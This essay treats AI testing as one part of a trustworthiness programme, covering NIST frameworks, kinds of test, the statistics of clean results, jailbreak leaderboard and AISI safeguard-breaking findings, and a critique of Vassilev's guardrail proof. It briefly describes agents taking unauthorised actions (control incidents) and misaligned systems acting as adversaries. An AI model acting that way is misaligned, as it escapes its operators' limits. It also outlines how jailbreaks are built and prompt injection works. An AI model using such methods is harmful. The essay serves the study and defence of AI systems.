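# AI testing as one part of a trustworthiness programme, with risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident response

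## What testing covers and what the other three activities do

AI testing means running an AI system under chosen conditions and comparing what it does with what its makers, buyers or regulators require. Developers usually test a system before release, and customers, government agencies and independent researchers run their own tests. A system can pass all of these tests and still leak data, give dangerous advice or let an attacker in. Organisations that want good grounds for relying on a system therefore combine testing with risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident response.

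### Trustworthiness, safety and security

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. One chapter of it, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), gives seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- valid and reliable: objective evidence confirms that the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and it goes on performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions
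- safe: under defined conditions, the system does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment
- secure and resilient: protection mechanisms keep out unauthorised access and use, and the system withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully
- accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and somebody answers for the outcomes
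- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached a decision and what its output means in context
- privacy-enhanced: the system respects freedom from intrusion and people's control over facts about themselves
- fair, with harmful bias managed: the organisation looks for bias in data, in algorithms, in its own practices and in human judgement, and deals with what it finds

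NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness, while accountability and transparency bear on all the other characteristics. NIST calls trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so a highly secure system that treats people unfairly falls short, and so does an accurate one that nobody can interpret. The characteristics can also conflict. Where data are sparse, for example, techniques that protect privacy may reduce accuracy, and NIST leaves such conflicts to judgement in context.

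One test result covers one characteristic of trustworthiness, or perhaps two or three. An accuracy score does not show whether an outsider can steal customer records. Tests mostly cannot measure accountability, because it depends on who in the organisation answers for a bad outcome.

Version 1.0 of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is still the published version, but the online edition carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

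Much of the confusion about what a test has shown comes from mixing up safety and security. The difference is whether somebody intends harm. *AI Red Teaming*, a 2024 post by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), cites NIST's glossary, which defines security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts designed to cause harm or damage to a system. The definition of safety doesn't mention an adversary. A medical assistant that tells an honest patient to take ten times the right dose is unsafe, though nobody attacked it. A thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) has breached its security, possibly without causing anyone physical harm. Safety and security overlap when an attacker uses a security hole to make a system do something dangerous, such as recommend the wrong dose.

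This distinction now affects the structure of US guidance. NIST's plan for its incident guidance, described in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, recognises that a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect outputs or unsafe decisions. NIST is considering a Part A for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

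### Four activities, four questions

Testers check what fails under particular conditions. Their work is part of a wider field usually called testing, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a proposal for a future international standard on AI TEVV, distinguishes the four terms, which are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech. Evaluation is the broad term for any documented determination of how far something meets a set of criteria, whether by measurement, interviews or other means. Verification is evaluation against a specification, and validation is evaluation against the needs of a particular use. Testing is one method of evaluation, in which the tester determines measurable characteristics by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure.

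A product can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose a bank orders an assistant and forgets to specify that it must recognise customers in financial distress. The product can pass all the supplier's tests against the specification and still fail the bank's customers. Validation requires knowledge of how the product will be used, which the supplier may not have. NIST's terms are provisional, as the TEVV standard was still a draft outline when NIST last updated its project page on 30 July 2026.

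Risk assessors identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe it is, and judge whether the residual risk (whatever remains after safeguards and fixes) is acceptable. They usually keep a risk register, a running list of risks with an estimate and an owner for each. In *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft NIST guide, Witte (2026) recommends that registers for individual systems feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior leaders can weigh technology risks alongside all their others. Testing cannot replace this work, because a test log does not record how much a failure harms the people it affects, and testing cannot determine what level of risk is tolerable.

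Vulnerability management deals with weaknesses that somebody has already found. A vulnerability is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a security policy, though people disagree about where vulnerabilities end and ordinary flaws begin in AI systems. Staff receive reports, rank them, fix or contain the weakness, and disclose it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the problem, then publishes on an agreed schedule. The finder's choice of whom to tell matters because other companies' systems may have the same weakness. For example, researchers found a way to extract training data from language models and told OpenAI, which patched it. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

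Incident responders act when a system causes harm or breaches a policy, or when an attacker compromises it, though they do much of their work beforehand. A vulnerability, by contrast, may sit in a system for years without leading to an incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It covers agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools. The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

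The three agencies also had to define a new category, the control incident. US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate security policies. In that definition the system is the target, whereas the source of a control incident is an AI agent that takes significant actions nobody told it to take and thereby compromises the limits its operator set. An agent's unauthorised payment would count, even if nobody broke into a computer. An agent that follows a prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text the agent will read) falls outside the category, because the agencies treat the attacker as having instructed it. The agencies define a near-miss as an occurrence that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable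 or imminent risk of one.

Under this guidance, as summarised in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, developers should also carry out a structured risk assessment before they start a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and should go ahead only when leadership is satisfied. A test therefore carries risks of its own, at least when the system being tested can act.

### The main kinds of pre-deployment test

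A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In the simplest example from NIST's outline, the score is the number of inputs from a specified dataset that get the canonical response. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and let evaluators compare systems, but a model that was trained on the questions will score above its real ability. One remedy is to withhold the questions from developers. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation will grade models on exclusive data.

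In a capability evaluation, evaluators try to find out the most a model can do, often at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to design a pathogen. On such tasks a low score is the better result, unlike on a benchmark of medical knowledge. These evaluations need specialists from outside computing. Sinha and colleagues recommend that teams consult chemists or virologists when the concern is AI-assisted weapon development.

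A safeguard test checks whether protective measures work. These include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and output filters, which block harmful text before it reaches the user. Testers need both harmful and legitimate requests, because a filter that blocks everything would get full marks on harmful requests but be useless. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that uses both for this reason.

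In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and look for failures, changing their approach as they learn. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as covering the whole range of harms that a model or system could produce. Its largest example is a public exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with a NIST pilot programme in September and October 2024. Any adult resident of the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They attacked three language models in three settings, trying to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser produce errors or nonsensical itineraries, and a film guide reveal spoilers. Spoilers are a trivial harm, but their inclusion shows that red teams can look for failures unrelated to security if somebody has defined those failures beforehand. Opening the exercise to the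 public was a response to the criticism that in-house teams know the product too well, lack variety and look only for harms on the developer's own list.

A penetration test targets the conventional computing around the model, such as servers, accounts, network connections and access rights. Security professionals try to break in, within a scope agreed with the owner. Spring and Bawa group it with vulnerability scanning and configuration testing, and report that CISA had already received requests to run such tests on large language models. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, treat penetration testing as a narrow technical method and red teaming as a broader exercise that also covers an organisation's assumptions.

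The word "pass" means something different for each kind of test.

| Kind of test | What a pass means | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | The score on this set of tasks reached the chosen threshold | The score fell short of the threshold |
| Capability evaluation (dangerous skill) | The evaluators, with their tools and effort, did not get the model to do the task | The model can do the task |
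| Safeguard test | The safeguard stopped the harmful requests in the set and let the legitimate ones through | A harmful request got through, or the safeguard blocked a legitimate one |
| Red teaming | This team, with this time and access, found no failure of the kind it sought | A route to failure exists, and the team can demonstrate it |
| Penetration test | The testers found no way in within the agreed scope | A way into the surrounding system exists |

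When a test searches for flaws, one leaked record proves that a leak is possible, but a thousand attempts without a leak do not rule one out. How far the clean result generalises depends statistically on the number of attempts and on the test's detection power, the probability that it finds a flaw of a given kind if the flaw is there. According to NIST's outline, results for AI systems will often be probabilistic, and evaluators generally regard them as time-bound because the environment and some systems change.

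Finding a failure in testing shows that it can happen, but not how often it will happen to real users or how much it will matter. If a red team gets a bare model to write an insult, the failure is real, but a filter in the finished product may catch every instance.

### Testing a model and testing a system

That last case depends on the distinction between a model and a system, which matters throughout this subject. The model is the trained network. Customers always use it as part of a system, which also includes its prompts, tools, data, filters, infrastructure and users.

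Test results do not carry over between a model and the system that contains it. Sinha and colleagues point out that individually safe and secure components can combine into a vulnerable system, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components by putting proper controls around them. NIST's outline warns against testing only the model when the aim is to learn about the system's security. The findings would leave out the infrastructure, so they would not reflect system security even if the test of the model were flawless.

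Engineers ordinarily test a system's parts separately and then test how they fit together. According to NIST's outline, this works poorly for many AI systems because models often behave unpredictably, which makes it hard to reason about their effect on the software built on top of them, and because the parts may influence each other in many directions at once. Neither the developer nor the end user is well placed to test the whole system alone. The developer understands the model but seldom knows what resellers and end users will do with it, while the end user knows the setting but lacks the developer's technical insight.

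Majumdar and colleagues argue that most current red teaming concentrates too much on flaws in individual models and neglects what happens when models, users and environments interact. They add that it begins after the system has been built, when design questions are hard to reopen. They divide red teaming into a micro level, which covers the model, and a macro level, which covers the system from inception through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement. At inception, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

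### CISA's case that AI testing is software testing

Specialists disagree about which existing discipline should take charge of AI testing. Spring and Bawa argue that AI red teaming, which they define as third-party safety and security evaluation, is a subset of AI testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV). They place AI TEVV within software TEVV because an AI system is a kind of software. If they are right, a company should extend its existing software testing process, which draws on more than four decades of experience, rather than pay for a parallel one.

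They support this by taking three features that people regard as peculiar to AI and finding each of them in older software.

Software flaws can endanger people. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, killed several patients because of a software flaw. Spring and Bawa identify it as a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order, often unpredictably, which makes it hard to reproduce.

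Testing also needs to show that the software works outside the conditions its makers had in mind. Automated braking in cars, for example, must cope with unexpected pedestrians, slick roads and drivers who follow too closely. Its designers have to consider the car's dynamics, the probability of outside events and the margin of safety, then test whether the real system matches their assumptions. AI evaluators do the same kind of check.

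The remaining feature is that AI systems are designed to vary their output, so testers need repeated trials, and a small change of wording can change the answer entirely. Spring and Bawa reply that ordinary software is unpredictable too. They cite a 2021 flaw in the web server NGINX that could let an attacker take total control of the machine by changing one or a few bytes of network input. They also use Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, to argue that there is no general way to prove any non-trivial property of a program ahead of time.

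The Therac-25 accidents support the case for a full programme at least as well as they support CISA's argument. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, all massive overdoses, which caused deaths and serious injuries. (CISA's post gives the date simply as 1986.) Much of the software came from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. According to *System Safety*, a teaching account of the case, the analysts assumed that the software had no design problems because it had run on those machines for many years without detectable errors. In effect, they took a clean record from one system as evidence about another. The sidebar *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* says that the manufacturer, AECL, did commission a consultant to inspect the code for the functions tied to the gravest hazards, including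 beam shutoff and dose calibration, because it found software behaviour so hard to quantify.

The response to accidents was also weak. At a hospital in Yakima, Washington, a woman developed a striped reddening of the skin after treatment in December 1985, and her treatment continued. AECL had modified that machine in September, after an overdose at Hamilton. Leveson and Turner write that nobody acknowledged a malfunction at Yakima until people understood the later accidents. The corrective plan that AECL announced in February 1987 included a hardware circuit that would halt the beam after a single pulse at an unsafe level. Leveson and Turner explain that this change to the system protected patients independently of the software, even against errors that nobody had yet found and that remained in the code.

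Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 was unusual because it had coding errors. Most computer-related accidents up to then had come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions or mishandled environmental conditions. Verifying software against its specification would not catch those errors, because they are in the specification itself.

CISA argues convincingly that safety, reliability and chance were already concerns in software before AI. Its case that the old techniques work as well on AI systems is weaker. Rice's theorem, for instance, rules out a general procedure for deciding properties such as safety for every program, but engineers can still prove things about particular programs, and sometimes do. NIST's outline regards such proof, called formal verification, as not generally achievable for large models, so they do differ from older software in this respect, despite the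 theorem. NIST's framework also describes the risks of AI systems as "in many ways unique", and gives the example of training data that change over time and alter a system's behaviour in ways that are hard to understand.

Spring and Bawa allow for this, since they place the similarity at the strategic and operational level and accept that tools and technical details differ. Their position is persuasive as advice about management, where it means having one testing process, one set of responsibilities and the same discipline about fitness for purpose. It would be too strong as a claim about method, though they probably do not intend it as one.

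### AI red teaming as a branch of cyber red teaming

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, made a related argument from a security perspective in 2025. They call AI red teaming a domain-specific evolution of cyber red teaming, in which a team attacks an organisation's computers as a real attacker would.

The starting evidence is a systematic review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. No paper in the review recorded a cyber red team exploiting an AI component. The AI papers all recorded an attack on an AI component, but none reported the stages that precede or surround an attack in security work, such as agreeing terms with the host or scanning the system for openings. This may partly reflect what researchers choose to write up rather than what working teams do, but such a complete split suggests that the two communities have little contact.

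An attacker takes the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it, so a team that examines only one of them fails to imitate the attacker. Cyber red teams also have practices that AI red teams lack: written rules of engagement that set the scope and legal protection, explicit models of who would attack and why, disclosure procedures, and shared tools. Security work expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices, and Sinha and colleagues expect it to cover AI in the same way. They grant that cyber teams also have much to learn from AI teams, because AI systems fail in ways that people do not predict, their inner workings are opaque, and many of their weaknesses have no known fix.

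Sinha and colleagues also report that people who disagree consider AI fundamentally different from other software. These opponents want separate centres for disclosing AI vulnerabilities and separate bounty schemes for finding them, and they fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that even if AI systems are fundamentally different, their vulnerabilities are not, because attackers use the easiest method available.

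That answer holds for attackers, but it does not cover dangerous advice given to an honest user, or an agent that oversteps its limits with no attacker present. Sinha and colleagues write that in misaligned systems the software itself is the adversary, and they suggest a parallel with the disloyal employee. In 2025 they judged that such systems appeared to pose very little risk. By October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA had written incident practices for such systems, which makes the gap more serious than it looked. Security teams may well be the right people to run AI red teaming, but they would need to take responsibility for failures that their profession has not usually treated as security problems.

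Majumdar and colleagues would consider both placements too narrow, because they see red teaming as a habit of criticism that managers and lawyers can practise too. Their view of what should happen afterwards is close to that of the security tradition. An organisation has to track the issues a red team finds, rank them by risk, mitigate them and check that the fixes have not created new problems, and they say that red teaming without this follow-up is only for show.

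### One leak, seen four ways

The four activities treat the same fault differently, as a hypothetical case shows. An online retailer runs a support assistant that uses an outside developer's language model and is connected to the order database. When a customer words a request in a certain way, the assistant returns another customer's name, address and purchases.

In a test, a red teamer logs in as one fictitious customer and tries to get another's record. After many attempts, the assistant reveals it. The tester notes the model version, the retailer's instructions to the assistant, the assistant's database permissions, the wording that worked and the number of tries. The result shows that this configuration can leak records. A test of the model alone, with no database attached, could not have produced this leak, so the developer's report might accurately show none.

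By the time a test finds the leak, the risk register may have listed "assistant discloses one customer's record to another" for months. The entry has an estimate of likelihood and severity, an owner and a planned response, such as a database rule that lets the assistant read only the logged-in customer's records. The test result raises the estimate of likelihood but doesn't determine severity, which depends on what the records contain. A leak at the same rate would rank far higher at a pharmacy than at a garden furniture shop. The assessor also has to decide whether the retailer will accept the risk that remains after the database rule is in place.

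Suppose instead that an outside researcher finds the phrase and sends the retailer the steps to reproduce it. The retailer's staff then manage it as a vulnerability. They confirm the report, rank it against other open weaknesses, and work out whether the fix belongs to the retailer, who set the permissions, or to the developer, whose model is susceptible to the phrase. They also agree on a publication date with the researcher. There may have been no harm to any customer, but if the researcher used a real customer's record to demonstrate the problem, the report also describes an incident.

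In live use, a woman asks the retailer's assistant about a late parcel, without attempting any attack or trick, and gets a stranger's address. The retailer's responders cut the assistant's access to the database, preserve the logs, search them for other conversations with the same pattern, and inform the customers whose records the assistant disclosed. They restore access only after checking that the containment works. If an output filter had blocked the address, the team would have had a near-miss to record, but the faulty permissions would still have been in place.

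## How much a clean test result shows

The retailer's testers could have spent a week on the support assistant, found nothing, and released it with the leak still there. A clean result means that a test found no failure of the kind it looked for. On its own, it can be weak evidence of security, because testers can try only a tiny share of the inputs a system will accept, and attackers choose the inputs most likely to work and can keep trying. How weak the evidence is depends on how good the testing was.

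### Testers see a small sample

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote around 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs in a program but never their absence. He gave the example of a machine that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Checking all 2^54 possible pairs would have taken about 10,000 years at the speeds of the time.

This problem is much worse for language models. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Most of those prompts are gibberish, and many of the rest are nearly identical, so testers don't need to try them all. They can take a sample and work out what conclusions it supports.

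Suppose the tester draws n inputs at random from the kind that real users send, and the system fails on each one independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this approximate 95% upper limit on the failure rate the rule of three.

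After 1,000 clean trials, the upper limit is 0.3%. If people use the system a million times a day, the clean result is consistent with up to about 3,000 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, but the tester can't tell from 1,000 trials. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take about three million clean trials. Whether 3,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. It may be acceptable for a film guide to reveal spoilers that often, but it is plainly not acceptable for an assistant to reveal home addresses.

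The bound also holds only under conditions that AI tests often fail to meet. Testers may write ten prompts and reword each one a hundred times. If the rewordings of a prompt all succeed or fail together, the real sample size is ten, and the upper limit is about 26%. The scoring also has to be accurate. If an automatic grader misses a third of the failures, the limit after 1,000 apparently clean trials rises from 0.3% to 0.45%. Finally, the system has to behave in use as it did under test, which can't be assumed.

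In 1993, software reliability specialists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how far testing could support the most demanding safety claims. Their main example was flight-critical aircraft software, for which the target was less than one failure in a billion hours (about 114,000 years) of operation. They showed that if an observer knows nothing else about the system, a period without failures gives only about even odds that the next period of the same length will also be free of failures. The same holds for separate trials. If every value of p, the probability of failure on each trial, is equally plausible beforehand, then after n clean trials the chance that the next n will all be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over a half.

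Littlewood and Strigini thought that testing could support modest reliability claims but not extreme ones, and they doubted that good engineering practice or other indirect evidence could make up the difference. Their calculation covers failures that arise in ordinary operation, so it leaves out attackers who deliberately look for failures.

### Attackers choose their inputs and can try again

Even an attacker with no skill can greatly increase the chance of success by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.001, an honest user who asks once has a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, while an attacker who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance. The attacker's chance reaches 50% after about 700 attempts and 95% after about 3,000.

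By the rule of three, 1,000 clean trials leave open a failure rate of 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who also makes 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, however. If a filter always blocks a certain request, repeating it won't help the attacker. Banning accounts after repeated violations reduces k, though the attacker can open new ones. But each refusal gives the attacker information about what to try next, so p may rise during the attack. A single success is often enough, because the attacker can reuse it or pass it on.

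Skill matters at least as much as persistence, and a July 2026 test of the safeguards on four leading models gives an idea of how much. FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit in Berkeley, reported the test in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). It collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Its software randomly combined the techniques into 1,000 attacks on each model, and experts guided the construction of another 500. The requests concerned weapons and cyberattacks. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one risk domain.

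Two of the four models failed often:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

If each jailbreak corresponds to one attack, the success rate rose from about 6% with random assembly to 77% with expert guidance on Grok, and from about 2% to 46% on Gemini. A tester who relied on the random attacks alone would have underestimated the danger by a factor of 12 for Grok and about 26 for Gemini. The experts used the same published techniques, so the difference came from how they combined them.

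The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a clean result, and a fairly good one. By the rule of three, at most about 0.3% of random combinations from that collection would be universal jailbreaks. This bound doesn't cover attacks outside the collection. FAR.AI deliberately left out the more complex and expensive attacks, which adapt as they go, and it cautions that a model without universal jailbreaks in this test "has not been certified secure".

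That caution was justified. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, reports that somebody used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that an alleged jailbreak limited to cybersecurity led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. One of the article's authors worked on the research that found the jailbreaks in the other two models. This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's result, which was about universal jailbreaks from a particular set of techniques. But a customer who had read "no universal jailbreaks found" as "no jailbreaks exist" would have been wrong about at least one of the models.

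### AISI's record of breaking safeguards

The largest body of government evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has been evaluating leading AI models since November 2023. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had studied more than 30 systems and found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. These attacks reliably extracted information that the developer's policy prohibits, and the answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This first edition remains AISI's latest overall account.

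In the same report, AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, testing both for biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier model. The expert needed more than seven hours on the later model, roughly 40 times the effort, and had to develop a new attack. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

A team with a five-hour limit, working at the same pace, would have found no universal jailbreak in the later model and reported a clean result, even though the weakness was there. A clean result therefore means little unless the testers also state how long they tried and what skills and access they had. The time to the first successful attack is more informative than a pass or a fail, because it distinguishes a model that resisted attack for ten minutes from one that resisted for a working day.

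The factor of 40 compares two models in one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI warns against reading it as a general trend. AISI found much less progress for some developers, for requests outside biology and for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users of an open-weight model can cheaply train away its refusals or switch off the filters around it, and the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host. Even within one category of misuse, some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

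This unevenness affects how far a published test result generalises. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies says recent models take between about 30 minutes and about five hours to break, depending on the developer. He adds that a model may look robust in its system card, the developer's published account of its testing, because the developer reports on the requests it defended best, and that users then quickly find other requests that get through.

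General ability is also a poor guide to robustness. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The strength of a model's safeguards depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into them. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable successor will pass the tests that the earlier model passed.

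AISI's testers have advantages that most attackers lack. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, an AISI post from September 2025, credits Anthropic and OpenAI with giving the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A criminal without that access might need much longer than seven hours. But hours of expert labour may soon be the wrong measure of how hard a system is to break. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool uses computing time instead of expert time, and computing time is easier to buy.

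AISI also measured compliance, meaning whether the model gave the prohibited answer, but not whether that answer was accurate enough, or clear enough to a novice, to cause harm. Its results are strong evidence that skilled people can get past safeguards, but much weaker evidence of how often people are harmed as a result.

### How far a clean result should change a judgement

Even if skilled testers break nearly every system, a clean result from a test that usually finds flaws is considerable evidence that a system lacks them. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how strong that evidence is.

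Suppose that, before testing, an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the system has a serious flaw of a given kind. AISI's record makes that a reasonable starting point for jailbreaks. Suppose also that the test has a detection power of 60%, and that the testers never report a flaw that isn't there. Out of 100 such systems, 90 have the flaw. The test catches 54 of those and misses 36. The 10 systems without the flaw also test clean, which makes 46 clean results. Of those 46 systems, 36 (78%) have the flaw.

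A clean result lowers the probability that the system is flawed from 90% to 78%. If the test instead had a detection power of 95%, it would miss only 4.5 of the 90 flawed systems. Then 4.5 of the 14.5 systems with clean results would be flawed, a probability of 31%.

Here is the probability that a serious flaw remains after a clean result, for several starting points:

| Detection power | Starting probability 90% | Starting probability 50% | Starting probability 10% |
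|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 29% | 4% |
| 80% | 64% | 17% | 2% |
| 95% | 31% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |

The lower rows show that strong, well-resourced testing is real evidence, so it is also a mistake to dismiss a clean result from a team with 95% detection power. But the first column gives the sceptics some support. An assessor who starts at 90% and wants to get below 5% needs a test with more than 99.4% power, and it would be hard to show that any red team comes near that.

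Several tests can together provide as much evidence as one very powerful test, provided that they miss different flaws. Each independent clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by the share of flaws that the test misses. Three clean results from independent tests with 60% power reduce the probability of a flaw from 90% to 37%, and a fourth reduces it to 19%. But if four teams use the same published techniques and the same automatic grader, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and their four clean results may provide hardly more evidence than one.

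Nobody knows a test's detection power exactly, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws to compare with the findings. Testers can estimate it by planting known flaws and counting how many a separate team finds, although planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. They can also run the same test on other systems. FAR.AI's result for the two models that withstood the attacks is more convincing because the same attacks produced hundreds of jailbreaks in the other two, which makes it unlikely that the attacks were badly made.

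Test results also depend on the testing budget, including in capability evaluations. AISI reports that evaluations usually cap the computing power an AI agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the measured ability. A model that fails at a hacking task under a small budget may succeed under a larger one, so evaluators who want a high chance of detecting such an ability have to allow at least as much computing power as a serious attacker would use.

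The assessor also has to define the flaw being tested for. If the flaw is that at least one harmful prompt gets through, the starting probability for a large language model should be close to certainty, and a clean test with 95% power only lowers it from 99.9% to 98%. A clean test shows more if the flaw is defined as a weakness that a skilled attacker would find within 40 hours, because 40 hours of work by skilled testers with at least an attacker's access has high power to detect such a weakness. Most owners need an answer to something like this narrower question, since they have to hold out against attackers with limited time and money. The answer goes out of date when attackers get better tools.

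### Vassilev's proof and its limits

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, claims to have proved mathematically that no set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt, not just that testers could never confirm that one does. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) adapts to AI a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, whose proofs a machine can check, leaves some true statements unproved. NIST announced the paper in June 2026 and described it as a proof that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts.

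The preprint, Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, gives the proof in full. It uses a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the lengths of computer programs. In outline it runs like this:

1. Take a policy, and consider all the prompts that it blocks. There are infinitely many, because adding words to a blocked prompt can give a longer blocked prompt.
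2. Choose a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many blocked prompts x, it is true that every program that outputs x is longer than n bits.
3. Suppose a checker, meaning a program that verifies proofs, could confirm this statement for some x. Then somebody could write a program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, stops at the first proof that the checker accepts, and outputs the corresponding prompt.
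4. That program is short. The number n takes up about log₂ n bits in it, and the rest has a fixed length. For large n the whole program is much shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of that length can output.
5. This is a contradiction, so for large n the checker can never confirm any statement of this kind, although infinitely many of them are true.

The reasoning in these steps is essentially Chaitin's, and it works given a reliable checker and a way to list the blocked prompts. But it does not establish Vassilev's conclusion that there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy.

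The unprovable statements concern how long a program must be to output a certain prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a guardrail would detect it. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without computing the length of the shortest program that prints the request. Vassilev draws x from the prompts that the policy already blocks, so the proof never produces a harmful prompt that gets through. The proof also relies on the program in step 3 being able to list the blocked prompts one by one.

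A guardrail that blocks everything is a simple counterexample, because nobody can evade it. Steps 1 to 5 still apply to it, since it blocks infinitely many prompts and there are still unprovable statements about program length. The theorem must therefore be compatible with perfect blocking. This guardrail wouldn't be useful, and it fails Vassilev's definition of alignment, which requires the system to process acceptable prompts, but the proof doesn't use that requirement. A theorem about the conflict between blocking harmful prompts and allowing legitimate ones would be very interesting, but it would need a different proof.

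Real systems also limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev has a separate theorem for this case. But with finitely many prompts, a table listing each one with the correct verdict would in principle be a complete guardrail, assuming that people could agree on the verdicts. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to go through all the prompts that fit into a modern system, but that is a limit on time and money, like the one Dijkstra described, and it needs no theorem from logic. The finite proof also has a flaw. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied there because the checker does not confirm the statement, but satisfying the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot confirm.

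No published reply to Vassilev seems to have appeared yet, but there is one to a similar argument. Alfonseca and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent AI. In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge answered that engineers can still prove things about particular programs, as they can despite Rice's theorem. The same answer applies to Vassilev's argument, since even if some truths about prompts are unprovable, they need not be the ones a defender cares about. CSER also conceded that a system can be too complicated to predict in practice even when no theorem rules out predicting it, which is probably the better description of language models.

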